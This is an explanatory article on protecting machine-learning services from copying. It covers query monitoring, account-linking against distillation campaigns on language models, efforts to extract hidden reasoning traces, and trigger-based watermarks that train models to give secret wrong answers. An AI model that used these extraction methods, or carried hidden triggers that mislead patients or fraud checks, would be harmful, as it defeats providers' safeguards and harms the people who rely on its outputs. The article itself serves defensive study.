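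To estimate how much an answer reveals about its training data, the provider divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. When a query arrives, these models vote on the answer. If 48 of 50 agree, the answer reveals little about any one training record and adds little to the account's total. If they split 26 to 24, it adds much more. The provider compares the total with what an honest customer would normally have reached after the same number of queries, and the computing time it requires from the account grows exponentially with the difference.

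To solve the puzzle, the user's computer must find some text to add to a string from the provider so that a standard scrambling function turns the combination into a result starting with k zeros in binary. The only practical way is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts and 21 take about two million, but the provider can check a solution by running the function once.

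The table shows results for a classifier of animals and vehicles. The "right kind" of photographs came from the same collection as the provider's own.

| | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | – |
| Copier with other photographs | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 23,921 seconds | 64.0% |
| Copier with the right kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

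The puzzles slowed the poorly equipped copier by a factor of about 160, but they slowed the better-equipped and more dangerous copier hardly more than an honest customer. The better-equipped copier and the honest customer both added about 2.8 units per query to their totals, so the monitor could not distinguish them. A copier with public scans would probably fall between the two copiers. And 23,921 seconds is less than seven hours, which would do little to deter someone who would otherwise have to collect and label thousands of images.

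The delay could also be longest for the patients who are hardest to diagnose. The models disagree most about ambiguous scans, so a hospital that treats many difficult cases would face harder puzzles than one that mostly scans healthy people. Charging a fee instead would avoid the wait, but the hospital would then pay more for the cases in which it most wanted help.

### Most alarms are false when copiers are rare

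As with flagged queries, most flagged accounts can be honest even if the monitor makes few mistakes. Suppose it catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. The table compares a service open to anyone with a vendor that has contracts with 200 hospitals.

| | Open service | Hospital vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 200 |
| Copiers among them | 5 | 1 |
| Copiers flagged, on average | 4.75 | 0.95 |
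| Honest accounts flagged, on average | 100 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4.5% | 32% |

The open service could not reasonably suspend every account it flagged, because more than 95% would be honest. For half its alarms to be right, the monitor could flag at most about one honest account in 2,100. Even the 0.3% false-alarm rate that Liu and colleagues reported would mean 30 false alarms for five copiers.

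The hospital vendor has a much easier task because its staff can check two or three alarms by telephone. They can ask whether the hospital has opened a new clinic or started a research project, and compare the answer with the hospital's contract. A second automatic test would reduce the open service's 100 false alarms to one if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but an unusual honest customer will often trigger both tests, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

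A false-positive rate also has to be stated per unit of time or per number of queries. If the vendor ran its test every week, two false alarms per run would add up to about 100 a year. One of PRADA's settings for traffic signs gave false alarms in 0.6% of blocks of 50 queries. If these were spread evenly, about half of honest customers would trigger at least one within their first 6,000 queries.

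False-alarm rates measured in the past may not last either. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), thresholds set for 1% false alarms produced 1.8% to 1.9% on later weeks of chatbot traffic. That monitor examined groups of accounts, but the habits of individual customers change too. Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the intended rate, and warns that honest customers testing a model's quality can look exactly like copiers.

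### Hospitals, payments and chemistry

Published tests of these monitors mostly used photographs, text, and survey or tax records. How well the monitors would work in medicine, fraud detection and drug discovery depends on the queries that honest customers send.

Hospital scans closely resemble the public scans that a copier would use, so comparing inputs is unlikely to help much if the copier is careful. A provider could check whether incoming scans match well-known public collections, such as the ultrasound videos used to copy the gallbladder model. This would catch only copiers who made no effort to hide, and it might also flag a hospital that was using the same images to test the model. The provider's best information comes from outside the queries, because it knows who the customer is and roughly how many patients the hospital examines.

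Invented queries are easier to spot when the customer is a payment processor. It sends live transactions, each from a known shop and card, and the provider can often check that a payment followed. Hundreds of invented transactions with no matching payments would stand out. The processor could still train a copy on genuine transactions, but it would struggle to choose the most informative ones. Requiring a computational puzzle before each answer would be a poor choice here, because it would delay shoppers at the till.

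Drug discovery is probably the hardest of the three fields in which to spot a copier. Chemists screen large, varied libraries, so an honest customer may submit 100,000 very different molecules in one evening. A monitor that estimates how much of the model's range a customer has covered may flag this as copying. After finding a promising compound, the chemist may submit hundreds of slight variations on it, which could produce the repeated small distances that PRADA detects. Delays matter less than for payments, because a screen can run overnight. But a provider would do better to agree the size and purpose of each screen beforehand than to guess them from the molecules.

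### What the logs reveal

To compare queries over time, the provider has to keep a record of them, which creates a new collection of sensitive data. PRADA stores the inputs themselves. It needed between 1 and 30 megabytes for a customer who had sent 6,000 small images. A hospital image of 10 megabytes is about a thousand times as large as one of the traffic-sign pictures, so the same number of stored inputs would take around 30 gigabytes for each hospital. An intruder who got into the store would find patients' scans from every customer in one place.

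For a drug company, the list of queries may be more sensitive than the answers. It shows which compounds the company is considering, possibly before it has applied for a patent, and a series of variations on one structure shows which compound looks most promising. Monitoring may add less risk in fraud detection if the provider already keeps transactions for other reasons.

Some monitors need to store much less data. The one by Dziedzic and colleagues stores one running total per account. Kesarwani and colleagues describe a version for decision trees that keeps only the lowest and highest values the customer has submitted for each feature in each region of the model. VarDetect needs only the last 100 queries. In principle, it could keep the 32 numbers each image is compressed into instead of the image itself, although compressed data can still reveal something about the original.

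If a provider stores only running totals for each account, an alarm is harder to investigate, because staff can see that an account is unusual but cannot look back at its scans to find out why. The provider could keep totals for everyone and start storing full queries only after an alarm, with the customer's agreement. A vendor whose customers are a few hundred known hospitals may be able to settle the matter by asking the hospital, without storing any scans.

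## Spotting copying spread over many accounts

A monitor that examines each account separately can judge an account only after it has sent enough queries. PRADA runs no test until it has recorded more than 100 distances, so it would never test a copier who split 5,000 scans among 100 accounts, 50 to each. A daily limit of 300 queries per account wouldn't stop this copier either, because the 100 accounts could together send 30,000 queries a day.

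The best evidence on this kind of copying comes from companies that sell access to large language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Each user sent about four requests on average, too few for any test of a single account to detect the copying. OpenAI then found related requests from more than 15,000 users.

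Other campaigns used each account more heavily. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It attributes them to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

Anthropic later attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives its peak as nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A limit of 300 exchanges a day per account would have cut that peak by about two-thirds, but the operators could have restored it by using 10,000 accounts. In February,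 Anthropic had described a single network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

### How copiers get so many accounts

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how copiers get access to models. They connect to the provider directly, through cloud companies that also offer the model, and through aggregators, which sell access to many models and hide who is asking. Grey-market resellers help them get round regional restrictions. Some copiers also buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a provider blocks one route, software moves the traffic to another.

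Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic found that a new account replaced each banned one, and that one network of 20,000 accounts mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Resellers that run such networks have real customers, so much of the traffic the provider sees is ordinary use.

The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate. They also want model developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see, because each may see only part of a campaign.

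They also recommend subtly altering the answers when a provider suspects copying. The same advisory reports that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Secretly altering the answers sent to a hospital's account would also carry the risks to patients described earlier.

### How a provider links accounts

The alternative is to work out which accounts belong together and judge them as a group. Anthropic traced the February campaigns partly through network addresses and the technical details attached to each request. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times, which suggested that someone was splitting one workload among them.

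The wording of requests gives further evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are hard to explain as ordinary use.

A single signal can link unrelated accounts, because a large service has so many pairs to compare. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, and one in every 10,000 pairs of unrelated accounts matches on some signal. There are about 50 million pairs, so roughly 5,000 will match by chance. If account A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, so chance matches could group hundreds of honest customers together. Requiring a match on a second signal, equally rare and independent of the first, would reduce the expected number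 of chance links from 5,000 to 0.5.

A vendor with 200 hospital customers has only 19,900 pairs and would expect two chance matches on the first signal alone. But its customers are more alike, so a second signal may not be independent of the first.

| Signal | How it could expose a copier | Why honest specialist customers might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Several supposed customers use one card or bank account | Hospitals in one group pay through a central office |
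| Timing | Accounts start, stop and speed up together | Scans peak on weekday mornings, and card payments before holidays |
| Infrastructure | Requests come from the same addresses or software | Customers use the same cloud company or software supplier |
| Content | Accounts send variations on the same input | Chemists at different companies screen the same public library |

Once the provider has linked a group of accounts, it can combine their queries and run its usual monitors on the total. The 100 accounts with 50 scans each become one customer with 5,000 scans, which is plenty for a statistical test. The test still won't flag the scans if they look like any hospital's. But the link between the accounts is itself evidence of copying, since an honest clinic has little reason to pretend to be 100 separate clinics.

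Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its responses. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and held 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Real people had written these requests for their own purposes, so similar wording would be a poor guide to which accounts were linked, and the provider would have to rely more on payments, infrastructure and identity.

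A company could do the same with a diagnostic model. It would sell hospitals a service under its own name, forward their scans to the protected model, and keep the answers to train a replacement. Every scan would be real, but the model's owner might still detect this because medical images usually record which machine made them. For example, a clinic with two scanners should not be sending images from 50. However, hospitals often remove such details to protect privacy, and a dishonest customer could falsify them.

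### Hiding the reasoning behind an answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is valuable training material because it shows how the model reached the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI now focus on keeping it from people trying to copy their models.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives early evidence that new measures reduced the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* sets out how they work:

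- For one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace. For two others, new accounts can no longer change certain earlier parts of a conversation. Older models, which have weaker protections, cannot read traces from newer ones.
- Two classifiers look for direct or indirect attempts to make the model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%.
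- Anthropic links accounts by payment method, timing and similar wording. It has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes within two hours of an operation starting.
- Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that repeated attempts cost money.

These measures also have drawbacks. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that such companies use to measure usage). Some honest developers had to adapt their software, and an innocent customer may now pay for a request that Anthropic wrongly blocked.

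In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test in which automated attackers, adapting their approach as they went, tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. On average, 54.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. A second test, reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, concerned reasoning from the current request.

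| Result | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Down 90–99% (Anthropic) | Reasoning tokens that copiers extracted | Real traffic on Anthropic's own platform |
| 54.0% to 0.2% (OpenAI) | Average success of attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt | Internal test comparing two models, each with its own safeguards |
| 22.9% to 0.9% (OpenAI) | Average success of attacks on reasoning from the current request | The same internal evaluation |

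None of these figures measures how good a copy someone could build. Anthropic's figure covers reasoning but not final answers, which a copier can also train on. It can only include extraction that Anthropic recognised, and some copiers may have moved to another provider. KultureGeek also reports that Anthropic had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new measures.

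In OpenAI's test, attacks succeeded far less often against its newer model. If each success yielded one trace, collecting 10,000 traces would have taken about 18,500 attacks on the older model and 5 million on the newer one. That would be a serious obstacle for a copier who also faces bans. But a real copier would choose the most effective attack available, and one attack may work well even if the average success rate is low.

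Another OpenAI study did train models on the outputs, but it did not test the new safeguards. The researchers gave one student model the exact reasoning behind a stronger model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. A second, initially identical student got only what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and tool use. According to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the first student usually did better after initial training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both could use the most computing power tested, and the second did better when they had less.

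Hiding the reasoning therefore removes some of the most useful material, but what customers still see can teach a copy a great deal.

### What a specialist provider can use

Most of this protection does not transfer to a diagnostic, fraud or drug-discovery model, because the customer is buying the answer. A hospital needs the diagnosis and a chemist needs the predicted binding strength, so the provider cannot hide these outputs, and a copier trains on them. The gallbladder-cancer model gave no reasoning, and Raj and colleagues copied it from labels alone.

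It might be worth hiding a medical model's detailed reasoning from copiers, but doctors may need it to check the model's diagnoses. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) makes a similar objection about software agents, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning and that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

Blocking is also more serious in a hospital. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of requests, a hospital sending 300 scans a day would have about two blocked each week. Each time, someone would have to notice and arrange for a doctor to read the scan without the model. Charging for those requests would needlessly anger the hospital, and the provider could easily wait to charge until its staff had confirmed that the customer was copying.

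Small companies, like the largest AI developers, need to worry about queries divided among many accounts. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini, while copying the gallbladder model took a twentieth as many.

Checking who the customers are does transfer well. At four queries per account, 5,000 queries would need 1,250 accounts. A vendor with 200 hospitals would notice if its customer base suddenly became seven times as large. A more careful copier might invent ten small clinics, each sending 25 scans a day, and finish in 20 days. None would look odd from its queries, but each would have to pass as a real clinic when it signed up. The vendor can check a new customer's registration, call a publicly listed phone number, and ask which scanners it uses and how many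 patients it sees.

Copiers can get around these checks if one type of account is easier to open than the others. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers most often exploited. A drug-discovery company has the same weakness if it vets its commercial customers but gives free access to anyone with a university email address. A seller of fraud scores may know its bank customers well but know much less about the thousands of small shops that sign up online.

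Sales through intermediaries create a similar problem. If 50 hospitals reach a diagnostic model through one imaging platform, the provider may see a single large account and be unable to tell which hospital sent each request. The provider could ask the platform to attach a fixed code to each hospital's requests, so that it could monitor each hospital separately without learning patients' identities. It would still depend on the platform to verify the hospitals.

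Secrecy would also be more suspicious if customers had a legitimate way to make a smaller model. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that companies sometimes authorise distillation to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. A chemist who wants a fast in-house version could then ask for permission and pay for it, so a customer who collected the same answers through several disguised accounts would find it harder to explain why.

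### Answers that change hands

Identity checks cannot stop a genuine customer from training a copy on the answers it receives, and the copier may not be a customer at all. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that model developers have bought records of legitimate users' conversations with language models. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. The users in those conversations may not have intended any copying, so monitoring their accounts would not reveal it.

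Answers from specialist models could leak in the same way. A hospital that sends 300 scans a day accumulates about 110,000 answers in a year, 22 times the number used to copy the gallbladder model. If it later shares its scans with a research partner with the model's diagnoses still attached, the partner has a ready-made training set. A chemist might publish predicted strengths for a whole library of compounds with a paper. A fraud-detection customer could give old transactions and their scores to a new supplier just to help it set up a replacement service.

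Privacy law may restrict what a hospital can share about its patients, and the provider's contract can forbid customers from passing on the model's answers for training. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and the provider may never learn that a customer has shared the answers. Even perfect linking of accounts would not help, because whoever eventually trains the copy never had an account.

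RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they make it more expensive or lower the quality of the copies. It addresses competition between national AI industries, where the rewards are enormous. A rival diagnostic company has less to gain and more to lose, because it has to put its name to the product and satisfy regulators. The risk that someone will later recognise the copy may deter such a company more than a monitor it can avoid.

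## Watermarks in models that classify

When a rival starts selling a suspiciously similar diagnostic service, the provider can check it for a watermark. A classifier's watermark is usually a set of triggers, which are inputs with secretly chosen answers that other models would be unlikely to give. The provider sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts how many of the secret answers it returns.

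### Triggers trained into the model

A neural network has far more parameters than its task requires, so it can memorise a few exceptions without losing accuracy. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used this spare capacity to watermark image classifiers. They gave 100 abstract images, called triggers, random labels such as "automobile" and mixed them into the ordinary training pictures. On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the assigned label for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked model did so for seven. The triggers did not visibly reduce accuracy, which was 93.8% for the marked model and 93.4% for the unmarked one.

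Adi and colleagues were worried about customers who buy a model's file and resell it. The file contains the memorised exceptions, and many of them remain even if the customer adapts the model. After the team retrained the marked CIFAR-10 model on a different image collection and restored its original output layer, the model still gave 72% of the secret answers.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose the provider has 20 triggers, and an innocent model matches each with a probability of 0.1, roughly what one would expect from a random choice among ten classes. The chance of k or more matches is

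Σ C(20, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of 20. For 12 or more matches, this comes to about 6 in 100 million. A suspect can therefore miss eight of the triggers and still look very much like a copy.

The result depends heavily on how often innocent models match by chance:

| Chance that an innocent model matches one trigger | Chance of 12 or more matches out of 20 |
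|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 in 100 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1/3 | 1 in 77 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 4 |

The last two rows matter for diagnosis and fraud detection, where a model may have only two or three classes. A provider of such a model needs more triggers, or triggers that unrelated models have rarely matched in tests.

The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent. If every trigger has the same white square in the corner, a model that was not stolen but misclassifies one trigger may misclassify the others for the same reason. Using unrelated images with random labels as triggers reduces this risk.

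The test can also miss a real copy. A copy that matches each trigger with a probability of 0.4 would match at least 12 of 20 only about 6% of the time. With 100 triggers and a threshold of 30, the provider would catch it 98% of the time, and the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent model would be about 2 in 100 million. A weak watermark can therefore still be useful, but the provider has to send more queries to the suspected model.

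### Why ordinary triggers vanish from a copy

A copier who trains on answers to ordinary queries never sees the triggers. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" when they add up to more than 1. The provider also trains it to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1, a value that never occurs in real data.

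On real inputs, the network computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and answers "yes" if the result is positive. A copier who queries it with real inputs ends up with a network that computes

0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1

which is almost the same rule. But when x₂ is −1, the copy's ReLU units replace it with zero. That leaves 0.96x₁ − 1, which is never more than −0.04, so the copy answers "no". It has learned the task and lost the watermark.

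The same thing happened in larger networks. On handwritten digits, the marked original gave the secret answer for nearly all the triggers, but the copy gave it for only 0.3% more of them than an unmarked model would. Across six tests, the average for copies was 6%. The copier had the provider's own training images, so poor copying does not explain this.

### DAWN: false answers that a copy memorises

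Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the watermark into the answers instead. For each query, the provider does the following:

1. It combines the input with a secret key and scrambles the result into a 256-bit number.
2. It reads the first half of that number as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below a chosen rate r, the provider falsifies the answer.
3. It uses the second half to decide how to shuffle the probabilities of the leading classes.
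4. It adds the query and the false answer to a list for that customer.

The same input always gets the same answer, whoever sends it, so a copier cannot find the false answers by repeating a query. The provider can also keep a copier from finding them by slightly altering an input if it calculates the number from the model's coarse internal summary of the input.

A copy trained on these answers tends to memorise the false ones. Szyller and colleagues used two copying methods against six image classifiers, and the copies repeated between 71% and 100% of the false answers. The customer lists can also show whose queries went into the copy. But checking a suspect against more lists makes a chance match more likely. With the 20-trigger test above, the chance of falsely matching at least one list would be about 1 in 86,000 for 200 hospitals and about 6% for a million customers.

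Szyller and colleagues planned for a million customers and an extremely small chance of error, which required 109 triggers for a model with ten classes. The rate r is the number of triggers divided by the queries a copier needs, so r is 0.11% if copying takes 100,000 queries. Across the six models, r ranged from 0.03% to 0.43%, a loss of accuracy they call negligible.

DAWN has to falsify a larger share of answers when a model is easy to copy, because the copier needs fewer of them. Raj and colleagues copied the gallbladder-cancer model with only 5,000 answers, so planting even 20 triggers among them would mean falsifying 0.4% of diagnoses. DAWN does not distinguish copiers from honest customers, so a hospital that sends 300 scans a day would receive about 440 deliberately false diagnoses a year.

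Splitting the queries among many accounts would also weaken the link to any one customer. A copier with 100 accounts would average one trigger for every five accounts. Szyller and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 256 classes, the provider could falsify enough answers to identify 35 cooperating accounts while keeping the share of false answers below 1%. Models with more classes are easier to protect this way, because chance matches are rarer and each account needs fewer triggers.

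A copier with unlimited suitable data could remove the watermark by retraining and keep the copy's accuracy. The DAWN paper argues that medical copiers seldom have that much data. That is plausible, but the gallbladder copier had 10,800 unlabelled ultrasound frames available. Nobody has tested whether DAWN's triggers survive in a copy that also learns from such images.

### Tying the triggers to the main task

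Jia and colleagues' own remedy, entangled watermarks, makes the model use the same internal features for the triggers as for its real work. In a diagnostic model, the provider might add a small pattern to benign scans and label them malignant. It would then alternate ordinary training with batches that mix these triggers with genuine malignant scans. On the mixed batches, training minimises

classification error − κ × (overlap, summed over the network's layers)

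where κ sets how much the overlap counts. To measure overlap, the method compares how close each example lies, in the network's internal representation, to its own group (triggers or genuine scans) and to both groups together:

overlap = average of −ln(closeness to own group / closeness to both groups)

If other triggers account for 90% of a trigger's total closeness, its term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the closeness is split evenly between triggers and genuine malignant scans, the term is 0.69. Training raises this term, which pushes the two groups together, so a copy that learns to recognise malignant scans tends to learn the triggers too.

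In Jia and colleagues' tests, copies kept between 19% and 66% of the triggers, after subtracting chance matches. Watermarking lowered the original model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and about three at worst. The team needed fewer than 100 queries to identify a copy with 95% confidence, but that standard would wrongly flag up to one in 20 models that are not copies.

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and reported that, on CIFAR-10, copies matched 99% of the triggers, compared with 19% in the 2020 paper. The difference probably comes largely from how well the original models had learned their triggers. The 2020 original had learned only 26% of them, while the 2025 original had learned almost all.

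Entangled watermarks are easier to remove than they first appeared. In 2020, compressing a copy until it matched fewer than 20% of the triggers lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points. But Xiao and colleagues developed a removal method that cut the share of triggers a marked model matched from 99.9% to 3.75%, while lowering its accuracy by only half a point. They attribute the weakness to making the triggers by altering and relabelling ordinary images.

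One watermark design uses unaltered images. The provider gathers pictures from many classes unrelated to the model's task and gives them all one label. The marked model learns to group these pictures together, whereas an unmarked model would spread them across its classes. An extra term in training makes the pictures' internal representation resemble that of ordinary data, so that copying the model also copies the mark. A second term keeps the pictures close together in the directions that copying tends to distort.

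Copies kept 81% to 97% of this mark, even though the copiers' queries included no pictures of the kinds used as triggers. After the removal method was applied, they kept 65% to 89%. Unmarked models scored 7% to 15%. The table compares the designs, but the models and copying methods differed, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Design | Triggers matched by copies | Accuracy lost by the original |
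|---|---|---|
| Ordinary triggers (copies tested by Jia and colleagues) | 0–9% | Almost none |
| DAWN | 71–100% | 0.03–0.43 points |
| Entangled, 2020 tests | 19–66% | 0.8 points on average |
| Entangled, 2025 tests on CIFAR-10 | 99% | About 1.5 points |
| Class-feature | 81–97% | 0.1–0.4 points, but 2.7 in one test |

Class-feature watermarks look the strongest on these figures, but their scoring does not suit a model with few classes. The score counts pictures that the model puts in either the chosen class or one other class to which they tend to drift. Any fraud model with two classes would therefore score 100%. The provider would have to count only the chosen class, which is weaker evidence after someone has tried to remove the watermark. In one test, that count fell to 20% even though the network's internal representations of the pictures stayed close together.

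### A deliberate error that someone might meet

A watermark trigger that fires by accident is more serious in a diagnostic model than in a photograph classifier, because the wrong label could send a patient with cancer home. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StealthMark* that common trigger patterns, such as black edges, coloured patches and text, resemble artefacts that occur naturally in endoscopy and ultrasound images. A patient's scan could therefore set off a trigger that the provider believed was secret.

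DAWN deliberately gives some real patients false answers. Submitting a scan again would not help, because the same scan always gets the same answer. If the provider also uses the coarse internal summary, a neighbouring frame from the same ultrasound could get the same false diagnosis, which would look to the doctor like confirmation.

If a watermark trigger makes a fraud model approve payments it would otherwise refuse, a criminal who finds the trigger, or an employee who knows it, has a payment pattern that the detector will always let through. A trigger with the opposite effect blocks honest customers' payments. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the provider falsifies 0.4% of the answers. The model would miss only one fraud every two or three days, but it would raise false alarms on about 400 honest payments a day, four times the number of real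 frauds.

The provider can reduce, but not eliminate, the harm from triggers by making them cause an unnecessary biopsy or a blocked payment instead of a missed cancer or a successful fraud.

Another option is to use triggers unlike any real input. No patient will submit an abstract painting to an ultrasound service, so the trigger won't cause a wrong diagnosis. But ordinary triggers of this kind vanish when a model is copied. Class-feature watermarks survive copying better but reduce accuracy somewhat. Unusual triggers are also easy to spot when the provider tests a suspected copy. A service that rejects anything other than ultrasound images would never answer the test, and an honest service might reject it too.

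The provider could also keep the rate of false answers very low. At 0.05%, the hospital with 300 scans a day would get one false diagnosis a week. But 5,000 answers would then contain only two or three triggers, too few to identify a copy. Low rates protect models that take a great many queries to copy, but the gallbladder-cancer model did not need that many.

None of these replies makes DAWN suitable for a working diagnostic service. Like added noise, it would be safer in a free trial with a clear warning.

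### Marks for medical images and tables of data

Yu and colleagues' method, StealthMark, watermarks models that outline a structure in an image, such as a tumour, without changing the outline. These models give each pixel a probability and draw the outline around the pixels above a threshold. When the trigger is present, StealthMark slightly raises the lowest probabilities outside the structure or lowers the highest ones inside it, without moving any pixel across the threshold. A standard explanation tool then turns this difference into an image of a QR code that identifies the owner.

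On four sets of medical images and five types of model, the check typically succeeded more than 95% of the time, and performance fell by less than 1%. The provider needs the suspect model's full probabilities, so the check fails if the service returns only outlines. Yu and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because clinics often adjust the threshold themselves. But a clinic could set the threshold at a level where the altered probabilities change the outline. The method also assumes that the thief has the model itself and tries to remove the mark by retraining or compressing it. Yu and colleagues do not show that the mark would pass to a copy trained on the model's answers.

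*X-Mark* (2026) protects a collection of medical images instead of a model. The owner selects some of the scans and adds a different faint mark to each, within the regions that matter for diagnosis. A model trained on the collection behaves normally on clean scans but misclassifies marked ones, so the owner can test a suspect model by querying it. This could help a hospital that shares its archive for research, but it too works by training a model to make mistakes.

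Fraud detectors often use tables of data and decision trees, which need different methods. *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes the first scheme for models that combine many trees. It largely preserved accuracy but did not cover gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost, one of the fraud detectors that Carminati and colleagues tested, is of this kind. Chung, Lao and Zhao (2025), in *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, fill that gap by retraining parts of the existing trees so that the model gives a wrong answer for chosen records. They compare four ways to choose the records, and each has a drawback for fraud detection:

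- **Records the model already gets wrong.** These cost little accuracy, but other models often get them wrong too. The method therefore picks a wrong answer different from the model's usual one, which is impossible with only two classes.
- **Outliers.** Few customers resemble them, but a copier's ordinary queries may miss them for the same reason.
- **The most typical record in each cluster.** The method keeps the answers for neighbouring records correct, but the error still lands where honest payments are common.
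- **Records the model is least sure about.** Their answers are easy to change, but an innocent model could easily give the same answer.

Chung and colleagues report that their watermark slightly reduces accuracy and persists when someone retrains the model. These results apply to cases where someone steals the model file. It is harder to detect a copy made by training new trees on the model's answers, because the new trees need not contain any of the altered ones.

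### Recognising a model without marking it

Fingerprinting leaves the model and its answers unchanged, so no hospital patient receives a deliberately wrong diagnosis. The provider looks for inputs on which its model already behaves unusually, then checks whether a suspected copy behaves the same way. *UniReFP* (2026) counts leaving the model unchanged as an advantage over watermarks, which can make a model less useful and introduce security risks.

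In *LiteGuard* (2026), each chosen input comes with a small verifier, a function trained to judge from the suspect's output how likely it is to be a pirated copy. The provider averages the verifiers' scores,

s = (1/N) Σ vₘ(suspect's output for input m)

and calls the suspect a copy if s exceeds a threshold. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, for instance, s would be 0.7. *IrisFP* (2026) uses small groups of inputs, each with its own threshold, and counts how many groups match, so one unusual answer matters less.

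Fingerprints are mainly suited to identifying stolen model files. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes a typical scenario, in which the thief already has the model, modifies it without harming its performance, and sells access to it. *Holmes* (2025) notes that fingerprints are much less robust when someone trains a new model on the original's outputs. This fits Jagielski and colleagues' finding that copies agreed with the original far less on random noise than on ordinary images. Copies often differ from the original on the odd inputs that distinguish it best.

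Dataset inference instead tests a suspect model for traces of the provider's training data. A model usually responds a little differently to examples it was trained on than to new ones, and a copy can inherit some of that difference. The provider takes some of its private training records and similar records that it never used for training. It alters each one step by step until the suspect model's answer changes, then measures how much alteration was needed. If the training records consistently need more alteration than the others, the suspect model was probably trained on the provider's data or derived from a model that was.

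Membership inference tests whether a single record was in a model's training data, and it becomes less reliable as the training set grows. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many records, so it can still work when membership inference fails. *Dataset Inference* (2021) reports, for four image collections, more than 99% confidence that a model was stolen, using as few as 50 private records, even when the suspect model returned only labels.

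To use those 50 records, the provider must send them to the suspected thief. They might be patients' scans or unpublished compounds, and the provider would have to submit many altered versions of each. It could ask a trusted third party to run the test, but that would require the suspect's agreement or a court order.

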